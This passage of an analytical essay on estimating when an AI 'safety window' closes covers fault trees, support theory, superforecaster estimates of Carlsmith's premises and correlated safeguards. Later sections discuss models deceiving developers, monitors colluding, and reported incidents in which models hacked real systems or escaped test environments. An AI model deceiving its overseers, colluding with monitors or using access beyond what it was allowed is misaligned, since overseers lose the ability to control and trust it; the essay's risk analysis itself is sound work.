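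The bets don't test whether people avoid high probabilities, the habit that is supposed to make products of many probabilities too small. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people gave high probabilities too readily. Participants said which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave the odds that they were right. Almost a quarter of these odds were above 100 to 1. When participants gave odds of 100 to 1, which amounts to 99% confidence, they were right 73% of the time, and at 10,000 to 1 they were right 87% of the time. In a second experiment, people who had just heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds did somewhat better but were still overconfident.

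These people were answering questions of fact, and a well-remembered murder story can make a wrong answer feel certain. Few people feel as certain about what AI systems would do after causing a trillion dollars of damage, so they may well default to middling probabilities. But the experiments give a reason not to simply tell forecasters to be more confident. Raising the probability of each of six stages from 80% to 99% raises the product from 26% to 94%. If the stages that a forecaster puts at 99% actually happen 73% of the time, the product should be about 15%.

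The worry about conditional probabilities has more support. When people estimate the chances of two real possibilities, and then the chance of one given the other, their answers tend to break the rules of probability. This makes conditional estimates unreliable, though it doesn't show that they are usually too low.

### Causes missing from the list

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied what people do when a list of causes is incomplete. College students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. They imagined 100 delays caused by starting failures and estimated how many came from each cause. One group saw six named causes, and the other two groups saw three each. All three groups also had a category for "all other problems", and the instructions warned them that the named causes probably didn't cover everything.

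Slovic and colleagues give the average answers:

| Cause | All six shown (93 people) | Three shown (29 people) | Other three shown (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
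| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "other", judging by the first group | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the group of 29, the missing causes accounted for 39 percentage points, all of which should have moved to "other". Only about six points did, and the students mostly spread the rest over the causes they could still see.

A second study repeated this result. It also found that people who saw a shortened diagram gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Similarly, someone estimating the window who lists misuse and misalignment but forgets structural disruption will probably give too low a total, even with a line for "any other route". This experiment gives reason to doubt allowances like the extra percentage point or two that Carlsmith adds for scenarios outside his chain.

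The researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those who saw the shortened diagram assigned 21.5% to "other", while the answers of mechanics who saw the full one implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "other" and the students in the matching group moved about 16%. There were only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that participants who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully for what was missing. Nobody has 15 years of experience with AI systems that could end the window, so AI experts may be closer to the students than to the mechanics.

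In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the likelihood of causes missing from a list. People may find it hard to think of unlisted causes, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs in, or they may trust the list to include everything important. The results suggested that difficulty thinking of causes is a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that unclear categories add to the problem. Reminding estimators that the list is incomplete is therefore unlikely to be enough. They also have to think of some of the missing causes, or ask people who have not seen the list to write their own.

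A list can also make a cause look too important. *Fault Trees* reports that people gave a branch more weight when the diagram showed it as two. An estimator who splits misuse into cyberattacks and biological weapons, but leaves misalignment whole, may raise the total for misuse without learning anything new. Adding more detail to the diagram had only small effects, so the main danger is in how the estimator divides the top level.

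### Longer descriptions and higher probabilities

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain such results with a general theory that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" to be more likely than death from "natural causes", although both phrases cover the same deaths. Replacing a category with a list of its cases is called unpacking.

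Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the list as a hint that the named cases are common. They asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equals the last digit of the respondent's own telephone number. People had no reason to take their own phone number as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

In the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A depends on how much support a person finds for each, written s(H) and s(A):

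judged P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose someone asks whether the window will close within five years, and finds 2 units of support for closing and 3 for staying open. They judge the probability of closing to be 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. They then list misuse, misalignment and structural disruption, and each reminds them of reasons they had overlooked. Support for closing rises to 3, which raises the probability to 3 / (3 + 3), or 50%. If they then list what could keep the window open, and support for that rises from 3 to 4.5, the probability returns to 3 / (3 + 4.5), or 40%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an estimator should write out both outcomes in similar detail.

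The effect can produce optimism as well as pessimism. Redelmeier and colleagues found in 1995 that people who read a list of ways a patient could survive think survival is more likely. An essay on how AI development could go well will raise readers' estimates of survival for the same reason that an essay on disasters will lower them.

When people judge only "the window closes" and "the window stays open", without dividing either, the theory predicts that the two probabilities will add up to 100%, and the experiments support this. The excess appears when they judge three or more separate possibilities, and it is smaller when they estimate frequencies. An estimator might therefore do better to ask in how many of 100 imagined futures each route is the first to close the window, and in how many the window stays open, and then check that the answers add up to 100.

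These results support the complaint that listing routes inflates estimates more directly than they support the complaint that listing stages deflates them. But if unpacking an event changes the estimate, that shows only that at least one of the two estimates is wrong. The longer description may lead people to exaggerate, or it may remind them of real causes they overlooked when reading the shorter one. In the car example, people who saw fewer causes gave a lower chance of failure, and the fuller list was probably the better guide.

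### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran the closest thing to a test on AI risk. It asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, funded the work. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and gave their final figures in May 2023.

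| Premise, given all earlier ones | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters' median (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
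| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their medians. A critic of multiplication would predict a gap in this direction, but it doesn't prove that any superforecaster was inconsistent, because the product of medians can differ from the median of the products.

Suppose three forecasters judge an event with two stages. One gives the stages 20% and 90%, another gives 90% and 20%, and the last gives 20% to both. Their probabilities for the whole event are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. The median for each stage is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. This gap is about as large as the superforecasters', even though all three forecasters multiplied correctly.

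A fairer test compares the product of each person's probabilities for the separate steps with the same person's direct estimate. The comparisons available from Carlsmith's earlier reviewers slightly support the critics, but there are far too few to settle the question.

The stages are probably not the main reason for the superforecasters' low total, because superforecasters also give low estimates when they aren't asked to multiply probabilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 88 superforecasters put the chance that AI drives humanity to extinction or close to it by 2100 at 0.38%, and the chance that it kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period by then at 2.13%. The experts in the tournament gave about 3% and 12%. The tournament's events differ from Carlsmith's, but the superforecasters' scepticism doesn't depend on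 his six premises. One participant disputes that most of them engaged with the arguments in depth, so the low figures may partly reflect a general expectation that extreme events don't happen.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, for which their medians multiply to 42%, twice his figure. They were far less worried about the last three, giving them 0.5% together, compared with his 25%. Carlsmith did not change his estimate much in response. He was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven, and he regards the last premise as largely a matter of ethics.

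For estimating when the window closes, the superforecasters' 80% for the first premise matters more than their 1% for existential catastrophe. If the window closes when systems like these arrive, the superforecasters, though sceptical of catastrophe, gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did that it closes by 2070. The estimate also depends heavily on how the system is defined. The same superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. The two thresholds differ, but Carlsmith questions whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

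They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, about twelve times the product of the six medians. Some of the difference must come from the later deadline and the broader event, so the number of stages can't explain all of it.

In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics and people concerned about AI searched for the cruxes behind such disagreements, meaning smaller questions whose answers would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and that neither moved much towards the other. The answer to one of the best short-term cruxes they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

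The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So someone can doubt that AI will cause extinction this century without being optimistic about AI. The project also suggests that dividing a long-term risk into questions people can answer soon may leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

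### Does dividing a question improve a forecast?

Dividing a question into parts may lower a forecast, but that does not necessarily make it more accurate. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon reported in 1975 that dividing questions improves judgement. Critics replied that the parts may be harder to judge than the original question, because people have often never thought about them. This objection is fairly strong for Carlsmith's third premise, which he found especially hard to think about.

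Researchers can use language models to test the idea on far more questions than a group of people could answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about subjects such as court cases, financial markets and diplomacy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

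On a subset of the questions, a model scored 0.132 when it had forecasts on smaller subquestions and 0.141 without them. This improvement of 0.009 was statistically significant but modest; the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on the main set was 0.015. Working through the subquestions also meant doing more research, so the gain may come from the extra information rather than from dividing the question. The result also doesn't test the chain rule, because a model can use forecasts on subquestions as evidence without multiplying them.

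An estimator also has to choose the right parts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict their cruxes, the questions their own forecasts will depend on. Models repeatedly forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers compared pairs of forecasts of the same event and identified the factual questions on which the two disagreed and which could have changed the conclusion. They then compared these questions with the cruxes a model had predicted.

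The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the questions had been assigned to them at random. Before one game, for example, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over points such as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Missing information can't explain the basketball results, since the model that predicted the cruxes had read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts. It may explain some of the Metaculus results, where the predicting model saw only the text of the question.

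Reber and colleagues studied disagreement between forecasts, not accuracy. If every forecast gives a stage 90%, that stage may be essential to the event without being a crux. Language models may also be worse than people at predicting their own reasoning. Even so, the study is a reason to doubt that a list of stages written before thinking in detail about the route shows where an estimate comes from. An estimator could write several separate accounts of how the window might close and compare them before choosing the stages.

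The evidence for accuracy comes from events much nearer than the end of the window. Bosse and colleagues' agents did their research in late October 2025, and the questions were due to resolve by the end of December. A forecaster who is wrong about such questions finds out within weeks and can try again on hundreds of others. If closure is defined as permanent, the window will close at most once, and a single outcome can't show whether 30% or 50% was the better forecast.

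Estimators can still use short-term questions to check their own habits. For example, they could ask whether a developer will release its next model by March, announce that it has crossed a named danger threshold, and limit access to it for that reason. They could estimate the probability of the whole event directly one week, estimate the three stages and multiply them the next, and repeat this for several dozen similar events. If the products are consistently lower than the rate at which the events happen, that is evidence of the bias the critics describe, though only for early stages, because estimators can't practise on the loss of human control.

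## Combining several routes that share causes

Once each route has a probability, an estimator must combine them into a single probability that the window ends. Few of the routes are independent, so the simple formula for independent routes is rarely accurate. A sudden jump in AI capability, for example, would make both misuse and misalignment more likely. The dependence between routes can affect the total as much as the probability of any one route.

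### Everything that has to go right

Soares, posting as So8res (2022), makes the disjunctive case in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He thinks most possible futures end in ruin, and that avoiding it requires a long list of things to go right. He says people often misread him as predicting one narrow series of events that ends in catastrophe.

Some of the conditions concern the state of the world. There has to be a way to use an early, still limited AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and a leading organisation has to know of it and accept it. That organisation also needs enough time to build, align and deploy the system. Soares thinks this very likely means that one organisation is several years ahead, or that all the leading ones are cautious and friendly. Governments also must not interfere.

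Others concern research. Alignment researchers must be central to building AGI, see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and work on it productively. They must do much of this before an AGI exists to study, unless the world can delay deploying misaligned systems until they have finished. The rest concern the organisation that builds AGI first. Its team must care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great time pressure, notice warning signs, and avoid splitting up or leaking its technology.

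If each of these is necessary, a single failure is enough for ruin. Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. The figure covers only misalignment, because he thinks misuse would be much more manageable once everything on the list had gone right. It also estimates the chance of ruin, and the safe period could end long before ruin occurs.

The list has about 15 items, and multiplying 15 middling probabilities would give a tiny chance of survival. Soares raises this objection himself because he had accused others of this kind of mistake. He answers that the items are correlated because they all depend on how competent humanity is. A world that can solve one of the problems can probably solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product. Adding more problems to the list cannot lower it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

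An invented example shows how much shared causes matter. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of handling AGI competently. If it does, it has a 98% chance of meeting each of 15 conditions, and otherwise a 60% chance. The probability of meeting all 15 is then 74% in the competent case and about 0.05% in the other, or 7.4% overall. An estimator who raised the average chance of meeting a condition, 63.8%, to the 15th power would get 0.1%. Doubling the list to 30 conditions would lower the correct figure only to 5.5%.

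Nearly all of the 7.4% comes from the 10%, so a single judgement about competence matters far more than the length of the list. Soares says this too, and names a rapid rise in competence about AGI as the one known factor that could defeat his whole argument. He is pessimistic about such a rise because of events like the COVID-19 pandemic, when, as he describes it, the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. That is fair evidence about one kind of failure, though researchers also developed vaccines within a year.

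He also admits that the items can substitute for one another, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. Carlsmith raised the same problem with the three conditions for survival that Soares had suggested to him.

A commenter called titotal pointed out a further gap: a failure on the list leads to ruin only if misaligned AI can then defeat humanity, which Soares treats as nearly certain but doesn't list. If there is a 95% chance that something on the list fails, but only a 50% chance that the resulting AI wins, the chance of ruin is 47.5%. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human ability in science is an accident of evolution and should be easy to surpass. He noted that in the board game Go, the last time a professional beat the best AI was only a year after AI first beat a professional. This example shows how quickly AI can overtake people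 at a well-defined task, but it is weaker evidence about a conflict in which humans start with all the factories and armies.

### One project or all of them

A critic of Soares's post points out that anyone can write any event as a long conjunction or a long disjunction, so the form of the argument proves little. The critic also thinks some of Soares's conditions are so likely that they hardly lower the chance of survival. One is that a workable strategy exists, which the critic considers more than 95% likely if the other conditions hold. Another is that alignment researchers take part in developing AI, which they already do.

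The critic suggests treating the risk from each AGI project as conjunctive and the risk from all projects over time as disjunctive. For the first project to cause a catastrophe, four things have to happen, and the critic gives each a rough probability that assumes the ones before it:

- The system plans towards goals in a way that would give it a reason to take over if it were misaligned (35%).
- Its developers fail to align it (25%).
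- It gets access to resources in the outside world (75%).
- It is powerful enough to take over, alone or with other AI systems (80%).

The product is 5.25%. Even with the much more pessimistic figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95%, the product is about 45%, so humanity would still be more likely than not to survive the first project. But humanity also has to survive all the later projects, and the critic puts the total risk at about 25%.

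If every project carried an independent risk of 5.25%, six projects would bring the total to 28%, and 50 would bring it to 93%. The critic expects a very large number of AGIs, so the estimate of 25% also depends on outcomes being highly correlated and on the risk per project falling as people get better at alignment and monitoring, partly with help from aligned AI. Relying on that help makes the estimate circular as a forecast of the window, like those of Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog.

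The distinction between one project and many is still useful and supports Lifland's point about counting every developer who could release a dangerous system. The total depends especially on the least careful of them.

A disjunctive estimate can also easily come out far too high if an estimator lists many routes and gives each a probability that is slightly too high. This is the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. If 12 independent routes each have a 1% chance of closing the window, the chance that at least one does is 11%. An estimator who feels that 1% is overconfident and writes 5% for each route gets 46%.

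People seldom do this calculation explicitly, partly because there may be too many routes to list. More often they say that the case for catastrophe "is disjunctive" and let the listener infer that catastrophe must be likely. This is harder to correct than a bad calculation because there are no figures to check. Soares's post invites the suspicion that it does the same, since it gives a list and a total but no probabilities for the items. However, an argument isn't fallacious just because it lists many routes or depends on a long chain of steps.

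### What a common cause does to the total

Suppose again that three routes each have a 20% chance of closing the window within some period. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on how they are related:

| How the routes are related | At least one succeeds | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 60% | 0% |
| Independent | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Share a common cause | 34.6% | 6.9% |
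| Always happen together | 20% | 20% |

In the third row, there is a 25% chance of a common cause, such as an unexpected leap in capabilities. Each route has a 65% chance of succeeding if the common cause is present and a 5% chance if it is absent, so the average is still 20% per route (0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 5%). The chance that at least one route succeeds is 95.7% with the common cause (1 − 0.35³) and 14.3% without it (1 − 0.95³). Weighting these by 25% and 75% gives an overall chance of 34.6%.

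An estimator who asked separately about each route would write 20% in all four cases, so those answers alone can't settle the total.

The common cause makes it less likely that at least one route succeeds and more likely that all three do. For two routes, A and B, this follows from an identity:

P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

If two routes keep their individual probabilities, dependence lowers the chance that at least one succeeds by as much as it raises the chance that both do. Two independent routes at 20% have a 4% chance of both succeeding and a 36% chance that at least one does. With the common cause, the figures are 10.75% and 29.25%, a change of 6.75 percentage points in each. With three or more routes, the changes no longer match exactly, but a common cause that makes every route more likely still raises the chance that all succeed and lowers the chance that at least one does,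 provided the routes are otherwise independent.

Estimators who ignore common causes therefore make opposite errors in the two framings. If they multiply the stages of one route as if they were independent, their estimate is too low, as in the earlier example, where this gave 12.5% instead of the correct 36.5%. If they combine several routes as if they were independent, their estimate is too high. Two people who agree about every individual probability can therefore reach very different estimates, and correcting the mistake would raise the low one and lower the high one.

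Conditioning also fixes the disjunctive version, but here each probability should assume that the earlier routes in the list have failed. In the common-cause example, the first route has a 20% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the common cause is probably absent, so the second has only an 11.6% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 7.6% chance. The chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.884 × 0.924, or 65.4%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is again 34.6%.

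The error grows with the number of routes. If ten routes each have a 20% chance and are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, but with the same common cause the chance is 55%. When routes share a cause, the tenth mostly adds another way for the window to close in futures where it would have closed anyway.

As in a chain, it is often easier to estimate the common cause directly than to adjust each number for it. A direct estimate also shows how much preventing the cause would reduce the total. In the example, halving the chance of the common cause would lower the total from 34.6% to 24.4%. Halving the chance of a single route, both with and without the cause, would lower the total only to 31.9%.

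The factors that Carlsmith suggested for chains, such as very fast progress in capabilities, can also link routes. Intense competition between developers can link them too. It plausibly raises the chance of a careless release and of poor security, but it may lower the chance of losing access through a long pause.

### Routes that set one another off

Apart from any common cause, progress along one route can make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory blog, July 2026) discusses how the transition to AGI could go badly. It names misuse, loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, and a global shift towards authoritarian states, and says that these can overlap. The author guesses that if things do go badly, a "hot mess" will be responsible, meaning a combination of factors with no single cause.

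The essay gives an example in which the public blames AI for job losses and turns against it. This slows the construction of data centres, so computing power becomes scarce and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government panics and withholds all new models from the public. Only AI companies and national security agencies can use the best systems. China begins a secret programme of its own, both countries fear falling behind, and eventually one of them is tempted to strike first.

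Only the last step in this story is a catastrophe. But if the window closes when independent researchers lose access to frontier systems, it closes about halfway through the story, when the government restricts new models. Someone who estimated misuse, economic disruption and lost access separately could easily miss this future, because they would treat the other two as background when estimating each one.

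When one route can trigger another, the second becomes more likely. Suppose the misalignment route has a 10% chance in a calm period and a 25% chance after a serious misuse incident, because developers and governments are then in a hurry. If the chance of such an incident is 30%, the misalignment route has a 14.5% chance overall. Someone who estimates that route in isolation will probably picture the calm period and write 10%.

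Only the early stages of a route can raise the total in this way. If misuse closes the window and then sets off a loss of control, the loss of control may make the disaster worse, but the window has already closed. So small incidents matter most here, as they do in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes similar links. Competition may weaken safeguards, failures within an organisation may widen access to a system, and misuse may involve AI that acts autonomously. The paper scores each pathway separately but doesn't specify how to combine the scores, because nobody has measured how much the pathways overlap, so it gives no total.

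A shared cause can also make one route less likely and another more likely. Windows on Theory warns that measures against one danger may increase another. Restricting access to the best models makes misuse harder but concentrates power in fewer hands. Suppose a government is equally likely to restrict access or not. If it does, misuse has a 5% chance and a dangerous concentration of power 35%, and if it doesn't, the figures are reversed. Each route has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 38.3%, slightly more than the 36% it would be if the routes were independent. Lowering the 36% because the routes share a cause would therefore make the estimate less accurate.

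### Fault trees for AI

With several routes, each made of stages, some of them linked, it helps to draw the structure. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, apply fault trees to one family of routes. In their model, called ASI-PATH, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself or designs better successors until the result is a superintelligence. The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by that superintelligence. Two things must both happen, and each requires three others:

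- A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
  - It is possible for an AI to improve itself that far.
  - Somebody builds the seed AI.
  - Containment fails.
- The superintelligence acts unsafely.
  - Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
  - It does not make its own goals safe.
  - Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

Both levels use AND gates, so if any of the six conditions is not met, there is no catastrophe by this route. OR gates belong further down. For example, a project could build a seed AI in any of several ways. But the gate under "containment fails" is another AND, because all the containment measures in force have to fail.

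The choice of top event matters as much here as in Carlsmith's chain. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the idea, that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe. For someone estimating the window, the first branch would be enough, because a superintelligence with a decisive advantage is catastrophically dangerous whether or not it goes on to do harm. If each of the six conditions had an illustrative 50% chance, the probability would be 1.6% for the catastrophe and 12.5% for the first branch.

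Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain. They also attach influence diagrams to the tree, with arrows from decisions to the events they affect. These diagrams suit common causes well because one decision can have arrows to several events. Their example is human enhancement, which could help people keep up with AI and so make containment less likely to fail, but enhanced humans might also build an unsafe superintelligence.

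An analyst who calculates a fault tree's probabilities gate by gate, treating the branches as independent, will get the wrong answer if one cause affects several of them. Here too, the remedy is to calculate the total twice, once assuming the cause is present and once assuming it is absent.

A shared cause can make surprisingly little difference to the total, as the earlier tree shows. In that tree, either a theft or the release of a scheming model could close the window. The theft route had a probability of 6% and the release route 20%, for a total of 24.8%. Now suppose the developer is equally likely to be careless or careful, and that carelessness raises both the chance of the initial theft and the chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model from 20% to 80%. Both chances still average 50%. The total is 38.5% if the developer is careless and 10.2% if it is careful, which averages to 24.4%,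 less than half a percentage point lower than before.

The difference is small because the theft route is unlikely. The chance that at least one route succeeds is at least the chance of the likeliest route and at most the sum of all the routes' chances, capped at 100%. Here those limits are 20% and 26%, so shared causes can't change the answer much. Working out the limits first shows whether dependence is worth arguing about. They are close together for a few unlikely routes, but for ten routes at 20% each they are 20% and 100%.

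The uncertainty about each route may be a bigger problem. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from methods engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, and combine the known failure rates of those parts. Neural networks do not divide into parts like these, and an AI system may also fail in ways that nobody put in the tree. The paper compares modelling such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

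In this modified version of the traditional method, assessors search for hazards systematically, using a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, instead of starting from a few familiar disasters. They then trace causal paths between those features and harm in society, working forward from the features and backward from the harm. For each path they choose a band of likelihood and a band of severity, often an order of magnitude wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice.

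The systematic search is probably the most valuable part for estimating the window. In the car-fault experiments, people underestimated the probability of causes missing from a list, and a taxonomy gives estimators somewhere to look for them. Bands look less precise than the percentages usually given in this kind of estimate, but they reflect the uncertainty more accurately. If three routes each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability that at least one occurs is between 1% and 30%, however the routes are related. Most of that range comes from not knowing the individual probabilities. Writing down the assumptions also helps identify common causes, because an assumption that appears under several routes is likely to be one.

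### Safeguards that fail together

Dependence between safeguards is more dangerous than dependence between routes. Disaster happens only if all the safeguards fail, and a common cause can make that conjunction far more likely than if they failed independently.

Cappelen and colleagues call their four layers of protection a "Swiss cheese" model. Each layer has holes, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up. They say humanity's prospects depend partly on whether the holes are independent. A reader who gives each layer a 50% chance of failing, regardless of whether the earlier layers failed, gets a 6.25% chance that all four fail. If a hidden factor made every layer either 90% or 10% likely to fail, as in the earlier three-stage example, the true chance would be 32.8%.

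They give two reasons to expect some overlap. Conflict between AI systems and humans over resources or control would make the systems harder to align and to oversee. Limits on how reliable any safety mechanism can be also affect both layers.

One layer's success can even weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The ban was also a safety layer, but it needed an accident to trigger it. An estimator therefore can't assume that one layer improves and leave the estimates for the others unchanged. As Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't make preventing accidents a mistake, because an accident might not lead to a ban and would certainly do harm.

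In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine overlap among alignment techniques. They start with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 10%, so the last nine techniques add nothing.

Even partial correlation between failures can make total failure much more likely. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques at once, such as a model learning to deceive its developers early in training, the chance of total failure is at least 1%. That is 100 million times what it would be if the techniques failed independently. An eleventh technique would barely help unless it still worked under that condition.

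Dung and Mai checked seven real techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, to see how much their failures overlap. The conditions include early deception, collusion between AI systems, very rapid gains in capability, and tasks for which judging an answer is no easier than producing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the seven techniques, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that score well. A variant uses ratings from another AI instead. That variant and weak-to-strong supervision, which Anthropic studied in its April experiment, fail in the same six conditions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback fails in five of those six.

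These three techniques are also cheap and fit the way companies already train models. They overlap because they use the same training process and depend on the same feedback. Competition therefore pushes developers towards safeguards that fail together, which makes it a less obvious common cause of failure.

Other pairs complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge. This could expose a deceptive system, but it fails if the two collude. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. This does not depend on other AI systems, but it could miss early deception. The only condition that clearly defeats both techniques is when a model learns the wrong lesson from its alignment training and behaves differently in new situations, a weakness that six of the seven techniques share.

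Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails in unusual ways can be worth more than a more reliable one. Suppose a developer's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second safeguard that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first has already failed, lowers the chance of total failure to 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, lowers that chance to 2%.

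Their analysis, which they describe as exploratory, rests on reasoned judgements rather than experiments. At least one entry in their summary table is doubtful. In the text, they warn that iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AI systems, is open to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as safe from both. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which developers rely on heavily. The importance of a shared weakness depends on how likely the condition that exposes it is, and they do not estimate that likelihood.

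Monitoring depends just as much on independence. Windows on Theory argues that present models show "bounded misalignment", in which they may misread an instruction or pursue it in the wrong way but do not covertly pursue a goal of their own. If so, a model and its monitor have no shared agenda, and adding monitors helps. Three monitors that each independently miss 20% of problems would together miss 0.8%. If the models collude, the second and third monitors add nothing. The author, who writes in a personal capacity but has ties to OpenAI, thinks that scheming could still emerge in more capable systems. The safeguards' failures would then become correlated just as the danger increased, and reliability figures from earlier models would be badly misleading.

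The safe period lasts only while people can trust alignment research by AI, which requires at least one working check on it. If the checks are other AI systems with similar training, five layers of review could give a developer little more protection than one.

### One evaluation partner and three developers

In August 2026, Meta disclosed that its model had hacked another organisation, becoming the third large developer in a few weeks to report such an incident. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta attributed the incident to a mistake by its evaluation partner. The partner was Irregular, a security company that had also run tests in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI got into real systems. An Irregular spokesperson called the three cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking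 incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). If so, they are weaker evidence that such failures are common than three independent failures would be. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a separate matter, because the models escaped from their test environment.

The three cases are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three for the opportunity stage of the misalignment route. Suppose each of three developers has a 10% chance per year of accidentally giving its models internet access during a test. If each runs its own tests, the chance that at least one has an incident is 27%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%. If all three instead depend on a single contractor with the same 10% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one incident falls to 10%, and the chance of all three rises to 10%.

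If a year had passed without incidents at any of the three, outsiders might also have concluded that three safety teams were doing well, when they had learned only that one contractor had not yet made this mistake.

The cases are more independent as evidence about how the models behave. The fault made real targets reachable, and separately trained models from three developers used that access. Anthropic's models did so after being told they had no internet access, an error Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Because the environment was the same, differences in security between the companies can't explain the result. It suggests that current models tend to act alike when a hacking exercise accidentally includes real targets. If that is right, similar training is a common cause, and changing contractors would not remove it.

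Nobody outside Irregular can yet say how far the fault spread. The company told Martin that its investigation was continuing and declined to say whether other clients were affected. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that the review Irregular published on 14 August doesn't give the total number of evaluations that ended in an attack on a real system. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies. Before treating this as independent confirmation, an estimator would have to find out who ran the tests involved and whether they had the same fault.

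## Turning the estimate into a closing date

An estimate such as "a 46% chance that the window closes within three years" is useful to someone planning a three-year project but not a one-year project, because most of that 46% might fall in the third year. To give a date, the estimator has to estimate how long each stage and route will take, and durations combine by different rules from probabilities.

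### Sums, maxima and minima

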